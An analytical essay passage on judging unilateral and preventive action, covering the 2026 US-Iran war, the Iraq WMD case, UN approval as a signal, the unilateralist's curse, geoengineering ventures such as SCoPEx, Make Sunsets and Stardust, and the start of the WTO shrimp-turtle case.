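Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum under which Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States waived sanctions on Iranian oil, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) reported that the memorandum left the details of Iran's nuclear programme, a main reason Trump had given for the war, to a further two months of talks.

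The truce broke down after two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. American forces alternated between strikes and pauses for weeks, until Washington halted new strikes in early August. A US official quoted by Lawfare called this a deliberate effort to hit Iran, wait, and let diplomacy work. But in October Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, called talks with Washington "meaningless" and said they only led to renewed attacks, Naharnet's *Qatar says US, Iran still in talks to end war* (2026) reported. By then, two attacks had interrupted negotiations and a third round of fighting had followed a signed memorandum, so an Iranian negotiator had some reason to doubt that concessions would bring safety.

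At the start of November the strait was still closed and the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports. AsiaOne's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) describes an Iranian plan to lift the blockade, reopen the strait and ease sanctions before the two sides discussed anything else. Iran's foreign ministry said that nuclear talks could resume only after it had verified that its conditions were met, and that nobody had raised the possibility of sending its enriched uranium abroad. Trump told CNN on 8 November that new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

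Under the panel's fifth criterion, the balance of consequences, the war's clear harms are the deaths, the closed strait and the damage to the world economy. Its benefit depends on what remains of the nuclear programme and on whether Iran is rebuilding in secret, as Iraq did after 1981. Inspectors would have to establish both. Associated Press' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026) reports that Grossi signalled in June that inspectors would visit Iran's enrichment sites under the interim deal, while an Iranian diplomat insisted that they could come only after a final one. In early November the United States and Iran were still negotiating through Qatar.

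## Independent proof and outside approval

In 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on when inspectors should return to Iran's nuclear sites, and each side stood to gain from its own account of the programme. A warning from an actor that benefits when others believe it is weak evidence, because the actor would often give the same warning if the danger were small. Suppose a government that wants a war would warn of hidden weapons 95% of the time if they existed and 60% of the time if they did not. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance of weapons should raise that estimate to only about 61% after hearing the warning. If an inspector with no stake in the war would report weapons 80% of the time if they existed and 10% of the time if they did not, the inspector's report should raise the same observer's estimate from 50% to about 89%.

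The government may be honest and still give more attention to alarming reports than to reassuring ones. AI companies that warn about their own products face a similar doubt, which is one reason some of them let outside evaluators test their models.

Secrecy makes the problem worse because the government chooses what to reveal. Outsiders see the satellite photograph that supports the case but not the memo that contradicts it, and they cannot tell whether five reports come from five informants or from one. Governments have good reason to protect their sources, since an enemy who learns that a telephone is tapped will stop using it, but a government with weak evidence can give the same reason for secrecy.

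### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In September 2002 President George W. Bush's administration published the National Security Strategy, which set out what commentators called the Bush doctrine. It proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and hostile states, and to act "even if uncertainty remains" about the time and place of an attack. It called this pre-emption, though much of it was prevention. It also warned other nations not to use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression", but did not propose who should judge whether they had. The strategy also said that American forces would be strong enough to dissuade rivals from trying to equal American power. A suspicious reader could therefore find both a protective justification and an open wish for military supremacy in the same document.

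The administration still took its case to the UN Security Council. On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in breach of its duty to disarm, gave it a "final opportunity to comply" and strengthened the inspectors' powers. The inspectors returned that month after four years away. The American ambassador assured the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers" for war.

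On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence to the Council. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He said these were "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". The account of the laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence. The CIA did not question him until 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the account up. Powell also said that Iraq had sought aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes, but did not say that the doubters included the US Energy Department's centrifuge specialists and his own department's intelligence bureau.

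Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, gave the Council a more mixed account. In January he said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. On 14 February he reported that more than 400 inspections had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Iraq still could not account for large quantities of material it had once made, and Blix warned the Council neither to assume that this material existed nor to rule it out. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA was firmer on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion. His inspectors contradicted the nuclear part of the American case. They had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, thought the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges, and had concluded that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

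The United States, Britain and Spain had meanwhile proposed a second resolution to clear the way for war. They needed nine votes and no veto. Only Bulgaria openly joined them, six other members would not commit, and President Jacques Chirac said France would vote no. Bush had promised to call a vote whatever the count, but the sponsors withdrew their draft on 17 March and the invasion began three days later. The American and British governments claimed authority from earlier resolutions, including one from 1990 on the war over Kuwait. Supporters of the invasion blamed the Council for its unwillingness to act (*Screening power*, 2009).

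The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. It concluded in September 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also found that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild such weapons once sanctions ended, and had left others unsure whether he had any, partly to deter Iran. The group worked for governments that badly wanted to find weapons, so its failure to find any was more convincing than the same report from a critic would have been.

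These findings do not prove that Bush invented the danger. Blix later wrote that he too had at first suspected Iraq of hiding weapons. He came to doubt this more as his teams visited sites suggested by Western intelligence services and found little there. Officials in Washington tended to treat the same results as a sign that Iraq hid its weapons well. A government's confidence should not persuade anyone else if no inspection result can lower it.

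### Why a powerful state asks for approval

The United States did not need the Security Council's help to defeat Iraq. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, asks why powerful states take plans to use force to international organisations, and answers that they do it to give others information. Seeking approval constrains a state. The state has to bring the other members a goal it can defend, which rules out its most ambitious plans. It has to bargain over wording and wait while others try diplomacy, and afterwards governments with different interests watch it more closely. A state with limited aims can accept these constraints more easily than one that wants to dominate a region. In the terms of the Bayesian example, going to the Council is a feature that protective actors would accept more often than dominance-seekers would.

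Outside approval works only if the body giving it includes members who disagree with the state seeking it. A "coalition of the willing" consists of governments that already want what its leader wants, so it imposes little restraint and outsiders learn little from its support. Thompson thinks the main thing foreign leaders learn from the process is that the state's intentions are limited. Foreign publics, who have little reason to study a distant crisis in detail, use the UN Security Council's approval as a shortcut for judging whether the policy serves anyone besides the state that proposed it.

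Thompson's main case is the 1991 Gulf War. After Iraq seized Kuwait on 2 August 1990, Arab leaders suspected the United States of wanting permanent bases, and France's defence minister warned of American "hegemonic temptations". The UN Security Council imposed an embargo within days, but the United States and Britain let ships through for weeks while they sought authority to stop them. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, complained that asking again would "tie our hands unacceptably". Asking did limit them somewhat, because China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on narrower wording about force than the United States wanted. Resolution 678, passed on 29 November, authorised war if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January. President George H. W. Bush worried that the Iraqi army was using the time to dig in and that more American soldiers would die as a result.

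Bush also ended the war without going to Baghdad, and later wrote that an occupation would have gone far beyond the resolutions. The cost of occupying Iraq and fear of a power vacuum in the region were also reasons to stop, so the decision is imperfect evidence that the Council restrained him. Still, the political benefit was large. Nearly forty countries sent personnel, and foreign governments contributed $54 billion. When Bush announced the war, he described the United States as acting "in accord with United Nations resolutions" (quoted in Busby, Kafura and Monten 2020).

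His son accepted some of the same burdens in 2002, including four months of delay and a new round of inspections, but he also made clear that the United States would act without the Council if it had to. Going to the Council was therefore weak evidence of limited aims, because a government that wanted to dominate the Middle East could have done so on the same terms. Thompson accepts that the Council cannot hold a great power to its word, and cites 2003 as an example.

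About 70% of western Europeans supported intervention against Iraq in 1990, compared with 19% of Europeans in a January 2003 poll. UN approval cannot account for the whole gap, because Iraq had invaded a neighbour in 1990 and the later war was preventive. Pollsters tested the effect of approval better in 2003 by asking people to imagine that the UN had authorised the war. Support rose by 30 to 50% in most European Union countries and by 46% in Canada. But people may also have imagined that inspectors had found weapons, since that would have made the Security Council more likely to approve.

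Thompson argues that approval works mainly by conveying information, not because people regard the Council as legitimate. In 325 pages of Council debates on the Gulf crisis, speakers used "legitimate" or "legitimacy" approvingly of the Council or its resolutions only once. In France, 75% approved of using force but only 42% wanted French forces to take part, which Thompson thinks is odd if they believed the war was right. Neither point is decisive, because delegates constantly called the resolutions the will of the international community, which is close to calling them legitimate. People also often approve of a just cause but want others to fight for it.

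Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 without asking the UN Security Council for approval. Thompson's 2006 claim that intervention without some attempt to gain approval was "virtually obsolete" no longer holds.

### What a vote in the Council reveals

Voeten (2005) argues in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize* that governments and citizens look to the Council for political reassurance about what a war will lead to, rather than for an independent ruling on whether it is justified. Approval shows them that the major powers have struck a bargain and are unlikely to resist. If the strongest state goes to war despite a refusal, they learn that it has crossed a limit they may need to defend.

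If Voeten is right, the Council's approval is much better evidence of how governments are likely to react to a war than of the danger that supposedly justifies it. Resolution 1441 fits this view. All fifteen governments on the Council, including Syria's, voted for it, but each could read the text in its own way. Evidence that Iraq had the weapons Powell later described had to come from inspectors, not from the unanimous vote.

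Chapman argues that a vote can still carry information about the merits of a war, and that the amount of information depends on who casts the vote. Chapman and Dan Reiter had earlier studied American military disputes between 1945 and 2001, and found that the usual rise in a president's popularity was as much as nine points larger when the Council backed him. According to *Unpacking the Cues* (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, 2020), *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman, 2009) found that the rise was greater when the Council's members were states that usually voted differently from the United States.

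Bayes' rule shows why. The rates below are invented, and the observer starts at even odds that the war is justified.

| Who votes | Would approve a justified war | Would approve an unjustified war | Belief after approval | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| A rival | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

A rival's approval and a friend's refusal both carry extra weight because they are rare. Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, found this pattern in a survey experiment on American military action. Respondents supported the action less if Britain or France vetoed it, while a veto from an expected opponent gave them little information. The Soviet vote for war against Iraq, a longtime Soviet ally, was therefore strong evidence in 1990, and France's opposition in 2003 was more damaging than Russia's.

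These inferences weaken if members sell their votes. Secretary of State James Baker spent much of November 1990 offering concessions and side-payments to win votes for Resolution 678, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against it. A rival that has taken payment may approve of a bad war almost as readily as a friend would. Refusals can be self-interested too. France had commercial ties with Iraq and disliked American dominance, so some Americans saw its threatened veto as evidence only of French interests. ElBaradei's report was harder to dismiss as self-interested.

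### Experiments on approval

The theories predict that approval will persuade some people more than others. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) analysed surveys and ran an experiment about an imaginary American intervention in East Timor. Backing from international institutions raised support among Americans who valued those institutions and among those who lacked confidence in the president. It mattered less to people who already trusted him. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2012) also found that Americans were more willing to support military action that the Security Council had endorsed.

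The East Timor experiment combined the backing of the Council and of NATO, so it could not show which of them mattered. Grieco and colleagues (2020) tested them both separately and together. In December 2017 they recruited 2,017 American adults online and asked them about a plan by President Donald Trump to protect civilians in northern Syria with a force of 20,000. On a scale from 1 to 4, average support was 2.83 among people who read that the Council backed the plan, 2.92 among those who read that NATO did, and 3.00 among those who read that both did. Support in all three groups was significantly higher than among people who read nothing about outside backing, but the three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

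In the experiment, by contrast, approval had the most effect on people with middling confidence in Trump. Among the 56% with no confidence in him, support was 2.67 without any backing and 2.86 with both institutions behind the plan, a difference that could be due to chance. These respondents may have distrusted Trump so much that they explained the approval away. This is a problem for a preventive actor, because it most needs to convince the people who are most suspicious of it.

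In *Social Cues*, Chu (2025) disputes the idea that approval is valuable because it comes from a neutral body. In past American polls, 28% supported intervention in Rwanda in 1994 and 33% in Syria in 2013, neither of which the UN Security Council or NATO had approved. Support was 53% for intervention in Kosovo, which only NATO backed, and 57% for Bosnia, which both backed. In Chu's experiments, NATO's endorsement raised American support even when the Council had already approved, while the Council's approval added little once NATO had given its own. Chu argues that this is because people want to know whether countries they see as part of their own group approve. The pattern was the same in Japan, which is not a NATO member. In Egypt, neither body's approval made much difference, but the Arab League's did.

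The polls alone are weak evidence, since only 34% of Americans supported intervention in Haiti in 1994 although the Council had approved it. The experiments are more persuasive, but they concern wars to protect civilians, where observers can see people dying, so neutral judgement may matter more when the danger is only predicted. In January 2003, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraqi weapons, even though Canada and the United States are both in NATO.

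Few of these studies ask about the people living where the war would take place. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) examines how local consent affects support for intervention, using an experiment with 3,360 US citizens. American leaders regularly say that local people will welcome their troops, which is another claim by an interested party that outsiders find hard to check.

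### Penalties for a false alarm

Approval before a war does little to discourage a state from exaggerating a threat if nothing happens to it afterwards. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) argue that preventive war can be justified, but only under rules that protect weak countries from unjustified attack and also avoid the risks of doing nothing. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to strike would first present its evidence to an international body, normally the Security Council. It would also agree by contract to let an impartial commission examine the facts after the war, and to accept penalties, such as paying compensation, if the commission found its claims false. States that had opposed the action could have to share the costs if the danger turned out to be real.

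The contract would work as a costly signal. Suppose a state expects to gain 10 from a war and would have to pay 30 if the danger proved false. A state that is 90% sure of the danger will sign, because it expects to pay 3 on average and come out 7 ahead, but a state that knows there is no danger will refuse because it expects to lose 20.

But a state that is 90% sure and wrong would sign just as readily, as the Bush administration might well have done in early 2003. The scheme therefore deters liars better than it stops governments that have misled themselves, although the prospect of a large bill would at least give officials a reason to investigate sources such as the informant Curveball.

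A review also needs access. The Iraq Survey Group could search Iraq because an army had occupied it. After an air raid like the one on Osirak, a commission would need the target country's permission to enter. It could then examine equipment more easily than it could establish how the government had meant to use it.

The philosopher Steven Lee disputes Buchanan and Keohane's moral argument in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005). He objects that even a careful procedure ends in an attack on people who have not attacked anyone. Buchanan and Keohane answer that imposing a grave enough risk on others can itself be a wrong, and that the basic rights of the potential victims also count. Whether that answer is good enough depends on how reliably anyone can tell such a risk from a false alarm, which is the problem their scheme is meant to solve.

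The veto is a more practical obstacle, because a permanent member can use it to protect an ally. In that case, Buchanan and Keohane would let the state seeking approval take its case to a coalition of democracies, still subject to review and penalties. Thompson's theory implies that approval from such a like-minded group would reassure few outsiders. Chu's results suggest it would sway citizens of democracies but not Egyptians. The coalition would not have settled the argument in 2003 either, because the democracies were divided.

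A hearing would also take time, and a state might lose its chance to strike while it waited, as Barak feared with Iran. In March 2003 Blix told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The Bush administration could reply that Iraq had admitted the inspectors only because an army was gathering on its border, and that the army could not wait there indefinitely. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles, so waiting a few more months would have done much less harm than the war, but nobody knew for certain at the time that the stockpiles didn't exist.

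Secrecy is less of a barrier to independent proof than governments often suggest. They can give inspectors the location of a suspected site without revealing who told them about it. In 1993 the United States let the IAEA show its board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. This is harder when the evidence itself reveals its source, such as a recording that only one microphone could have made. A small panel with security clearance could listen to it, but the panel would be less convincing without members from rival states, and states will not want to include them.

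The hardest problem is that powerful states can refuse to take part. No commission could have forced the United States to compensate Iraq, and Washington could have vetoed any Council attempt to do so. *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* warns that permanent members that act against the law may weaken the Council's own authority. In a later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane proposed ways to supplement the Council, including letting a government consent in advance to intervention on its territory. Advance consent could help a fragile democracy that fears a coup, but a government like Saddam Hussein's would never give it.

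Other countries can still make it harder to act without outside approval by withholding help. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament declined to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a UN resolution would have given the government "something to work with domestically", and was confident it would have changed public opinion enough to allow more active support.

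## Acting alone on the climate and the ocean

Someone can start altering the climate or the ocean without help from other countries. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when any one of several actors can take a step alone, harmful steps happen too often, even if they all mean well. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

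### How the curse works

The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and overpay. Similarly, the actor who takes a disputed step is the one with the most favourable estimate of it.

Suppose five actors are considering a step that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. For *N* actors who each have a probability *p* of error, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which reaches 88% for twenty actors with the same 10% error rate. The risk is lower if the actors all rely on the same climate model, because they will tend to be wrong together. If their errors always coincided, the risk would stay at 10% however many actors there were.

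Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The actors can share their evidence and arguments before anyone decides, though they may still disagree afterwards. Each actor can also lower its estimate of the step's probable value to account for everyone else having declined to take it. In their model with four actors, an actor should go ahead only if the benefit it estimates is larger than the typical error in such estimates. Finally, the actors can keep their own opinions but follow an existing law or the result of a vote. In the five-actor example, a majority would approve the harmful step only if three actors made the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1%.

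Deference can also block good acts. Suppose a step is beneficial but so unfamiliar that each of the five has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If any of them may act alone, the step happens 92% of the time, compared with 32% under majority rule. The paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. His colleagues with security clearance would probably have voted against the leak. The paper replies that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote could include outsiders. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this passage as a concession that history does not support the argument, but the passage says only that the record is unclear.

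Requiring unanimity doesn't solve the unilateralist's curse, because a single mistaken veto can then block a good measure. If each of the five actors has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the measure, they will block it 41% of the time.

### The free driver

Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere fits this pattern, and it adds a conflict of interest. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to free-ride and leave the work to others. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2012) that cooling has the opposite problem, because it is so cheap that one state that believes itself in peril could do it alone. Whoever wants the most cooling then becomes a "free driver" and sets the level for everybody. The curse comes from mistakes, but the free-driver problem would remain even if every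 country knew exactly what the particles would do, because hot and cold countries want different temperatures.

If five countries want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0°C of cooling, and each can add cooling but none can remove it, all five get 1.0°C. If a country loses 3 units for each tenth of a degree too much and 1 unit for each tenth too little, the total loss is 84. Weitzman's remedy is a supermajority vote, which in his model produces the best outcome for the group as a whole. The right threshold in this example is the loss per tenth too much divided by the sum of the two losses, or three-quarters. Four of the five countries must therefore want more cooling before the level rises, so it stops at 0.2°C, where the total loss is 20, the lowest possible. The rule works only if the free driver, the country that wants the most cooling, obeys it, even though it loses the most by doing so.

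Researchers disagree about how many actors could do this. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, considered a programme to lower global temperature by 1°C by mid-century. It would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft, which they think only ten states could manage. Only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. Yet in a New Scientist poll described by HeraldNet, more than half of researchers expected a rogue actor, such as a company, a billionaire or a single state, to be the one that deploys the technology. The two views are compatible if the rogue actor is a great power, or if a small actor starts a deployment it cannot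 sustain.

A country that objected could try to undo the cooling, for instance by releasing a potent, short-lived greenhouse gas. Researchers call this counter-geoengineering, and it too would be a protective act that alters everyone's weather. In 2019 Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz modelled what would happen if countries had this option. In their model it stopped the free driver from getting its way, but the outcome depended on how far apart the countries' preferences were. In some cases the countries agreed to cool together or to do nothing. In the worst case some cooled while others heated, which left them worse off.

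### Iron off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 a boat spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off Canada. Iron feeds plankton, which take up carbon dioxide as they grow. Russ George, an American businessman, was working on the project with a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett, although the magazine Prospect describes it as his act. The villagers had voted to put up about 2.5 million Canadian dollars, hoping to revive their salmon and sell carbon credits.

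The project therefore had the consent of one community. The Council of the Haida Nation, which represents the Haida people as a whole, dissociated itself from the project once it became public. Canada's environment ministry opened an investigation and searched the company's offices. The village's vote could authorize risking its own money, but the plankton bloom covered thousands of square kilometres of open sea. Pink salmon returned in large numbers the next year, but nobody could show that the iron was the cause because no comparable area had been left without iron as a control.

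The governments that belong to the London Convention and London Protocol, two treaties on dumping at sea, had agreed in 2008 that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, but their resolution was not binding. After the Haida Gwaii release in 2012 they expressed grave concern, and in October 2013 they adopted an amendment to the Protocol that would make this restriction binding and let them add other kinds of marine geoengineering later. The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the Protocol's parties accept it, and by 2025 only a handful had. Bostrom and colleagues want actors to defer to institutions of this kind, but this one still had no binding rule on ocean fertilisation more than a decade after the release.

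### A Harvard balloon in Sweden

Researchers at Harvard University planned a far smaller experiment and took far more care over it. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was to release particles from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how they behaved. Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019, and the researchers promised not to fly without its approval. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested only steering and communications. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory of one of the project's leaders, stressed that the balloon would carry no particles or equipment to release them, and that more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019 alone.

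The Saami Council represents organisations of the Saami, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and north-western Russia. In February 2021 it and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee, which Harvard had chosen and which had no Swedish member. They complained that the team had made an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation without, as far as the signatories knew, applying for permits or talking to the Swedish government or the Saami (Saami Council, 2021). They also made a much broader demand, that nobody should advance such technology "in the absence of full, global consensus on its acceptability".

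Early talks might have addressed the complaint about consultation, but they could hardly have met the demand for consensus. That would give every government and people a veto, creating the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which a single party could block a worthwhile measure. The signatories demanded consensus because the harm might be irreversible. Once the world relied on particles to mask a large amount of warming, a sudden stop would bring on that warming within a few years.

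The committee recommended a pause until the public in Sweden, including the Saami, had been consulted, and the researchers agreed. In March 2021 Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation called off that year's flight. According to the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024), the researchers announced in late 2023 that they planned to suspend the whole project, and the committee closed in March 2024.

The objection stopped the flight, but the public discussion never took place, so it is unclear from this case whether consultation would have changed anyone's judgement. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, blames the timing. The committee was formed several years into the project, so its members could not influence early choices, and some outsiders accused Harvard of creating it to justify the experiment.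 Bedsworth also quotes one of the project's lead investigators as saying "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way".

The lesson that investigator drew is doubtful, because the team had been open about its plans but had asked late, and the Saami Council objected to both the plans and the late request. Still, other researchers may reach the same conclusion. In Alameda, California, elected officials voted in 2024 to stop an experiment that sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. Bedsworth respects their decision and attributes it partly to the lack of genuine public engagement, but fears that such episodes will push research out of public view.

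### Balloons over Mexico

Make Sunsets, the start-up that sells cooling credits, acted without asking anyone. Reuters' *How two weather balloons led Mexico to ban solar geoengineering* reports that its founder, Luke Iseman, released two weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Baja California in April 2022. He did not know what became of them. The firm planned to charge $10 per gram of the gas, and Prospect reports that it attracted $750,000 in venture capital.

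Mexico's environment ministry, Semarnat, responded in January 2023. Its statement, *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023), said the firm had acted without notice and without the consent of the government or nearby communities. It also cited a 2010 moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. The moratorium is not legally binding and exempts small scientific studies, but the firm would have had difficulty claiming that exemption because it did not track its balloons.

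Iseman's defence is that the climate is an emergency. "We shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it," he told the magazine Noema in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. He added that nobody had asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change. This is a fair point, since emissions also alter everyone's climate without their consent. But the defence covers only acts that might help. Biermann (2023), a political scientist who campaigns against solar geoengineering, reports that the firm planned to release 10 to 500 grams on each further flight, while full-scale cooling would take millions of tonnes. The balloons could not have cooled anything measurably, so their main effect was political.

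That effect went against the firm's cause. Mexico's announcement did not distinguish commercial sales from scientific research, and *“Make Sunsets” in Mexico* (Daly, Mastroleo and Carabajal, 2025) warns that it could stop responsible research along with irresponsible stunts. The paper's analysis of media coverage found that unintended effects on the planet made up 29% of the risks mentioned, lack of governance 16%, and lack of commitment to local communities 7%. Asking local people first would therefore have answered only part of the criticism. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the firm had enough cash for another 13 months.

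### Stardust Solutions

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American geoengineering company, says it will not deploy its technology until governments authorise it. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said this in October 2025, when the company raised $60 million of its $75 million in funding, according to *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* (Meyer, 2025).

For years Stardust kept its particle secret and made outside scientists sign non-disclosure agreements. In May 2026 it revealed that the particle is a sphere of amorphous silica half a micron wide, and posted six papers on its technology. Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* that the company is seeking patents, and that in 2023 it showed investors a plan for full deployment as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. The company says the plan no longer reflects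 its thinking.

Stardust's promise to wait for governments is weak evidence of its motives, because governments are its only likely customers and it has no aircraft fleet. The promise also doesn't specify how many governments must agree. If one is enough, the most eager government decides for all, which is the free-driver problem again. Stardust also has a financial reason to encourage governments to use its technology. Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official who advised the company, notes in SRM360's *Governance recommendations for Stardust* that investors will see a return only if somebody eventually buys the technology. Politico's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* accused the company of trying to influence American lawmakers out of public view.

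In April 2026 Stardust published guiding principles and a list of safety requirements. SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* collected the reactions. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit that promotes public debate on solar geoengineering, objected that the company had written its own rules and had not provided for an independent check on them. Pasztor welcomed the principles but said that without details of how Stardust applied them, the exercise was "more PR than real transparency". Marianna Linz, an atmospheric scientist, thought many of the principles were reasonable but said the company was violating them by keeping its research secret.

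Yedvab replied that Stardust would publish its science and disclose the particle in the coming months, and it did so in May. The disclosure was more useful than the principles because critics can now test the silica themselves. But the company had already chosen its particle and business model, so outsiders could no longer influence either choice. Talati repeated her objection after the disclosure, saying that a company cannot define safety and then certify itself.

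Pasztor's role shows that consultation can serve two purposes. Politico's *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun* describes Yedvab asking him how to build the public credibility that Stardust would need to win government contracts. Pasztor's advice may have made the company more open, but a firm that wanted only the contracts would have hired him too.

### Emergency action or a non-use agreement

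A state whose people were dying in heatwaves would have a much stronger claim to act alone than Make Sunsets, a firm selling credits. Governments have negotiated over emissions for more than thirty years, and the United Nations now accepts that keeping warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. One organiser, Joshua Elliott, told Heatmap News in *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) that existing policy could no longer lead to a safe and fair climate. If every country must agree before anyone cools the planet, the countries least hurt by the heat can block action by countries where it is killing people.

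Anyone making that claim would still need evidence that the cooling would help, and would have to address the effects on countries whose rainfall might change. A failure of collective decisions on emissions does not give one country the right to decide for those countries whether to take that risk.

Since 2022, hundreds of researchers have signed a proposal for a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. It asks governments to deny the technology public money and patents, and to rule out outdoor experiments and deployment. Supporters argue mainly that no institution could govern the planet's temperature fairly for the many decades that cooling would have to last. They also fear that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, Bruggink, Low and colleagues asked why advocates of geoengineering were surprised when a company raised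 $60 million for it.

Such an agreement would reduce the number of actors able to cause harm, but only among its signatories. A ban on research could also make the remaining actors more likely to err, since they would have less shared evidence to correct their mistakes. Hannah Safford, a former White House climate adviser, told Hiar that the American government is leaving the field to other countries and companies because it is more interested in banning climate science than in governing new technology.

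People in poorer countries, whom both sides often invoke, have mixed views. In 2024 Chad Baum and colleagues published surveys of 30,284 people in 30 countries. People in the global South supported solar geoengineering more than people in the North did, but they also worried more that it would distribute risks unequally between rich and poor countries. Neither those who want a ban on their behalf nor a company or northern government can assume their agreement, since people may accept a technology without trusting a particular actor to control it.

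A temporary pause is another option. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. They resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a case of scientists creating a joint procedure where none existed. Those scientists were few and depended largely on public grants, so a funder could enforce the guidelines. Stardust depends on private investors, who would wait longer for any return if it paused. No funder has similar power over the United States or China.

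## Environmental rules imposed on outsiders

A global agreement on geoengineering may take decades, and talks on other environmental problems can be just as slow. Some states therefore act alone and impose rules on foreign ships, fishing boats and factories. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky defended some of these measures in *What's So Bad about Unilateral Action to Protect the Environment?*, a 2000 article in the European Journal of International Law. He argued that effective joint action is often impossible, so the choice may be between acting alone and doing nothing. One state's action can also prompt others to agree on a common rule.

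Bodansky treated unilateralism as a matter of degree. A state may impose a purely national policy, or it may act alone to promote a norm that many states already share. He wanted to judge each measure, and each failure to act, by whether it advances the desired ends. But the state with the biggest market or navy may choose those ends. Two years earlier, judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) had faced this difficulty in a dispute over shrimp and sea turtles, and looked closely at how the state applying the pressure treated the countries subject to it.

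### The American shrimp ban

Shrimp trawlers drown sea turtles that swim into their nets. A turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch, lets most of them out. The United States required its own trawlers to use the devices under rules that took full effect in 1990. In 1989, Congress passed Section 609, which barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles unless the State Department certified the exporting country. The law also required the government to open treaty talks with the countries concerned "as soon as possible".

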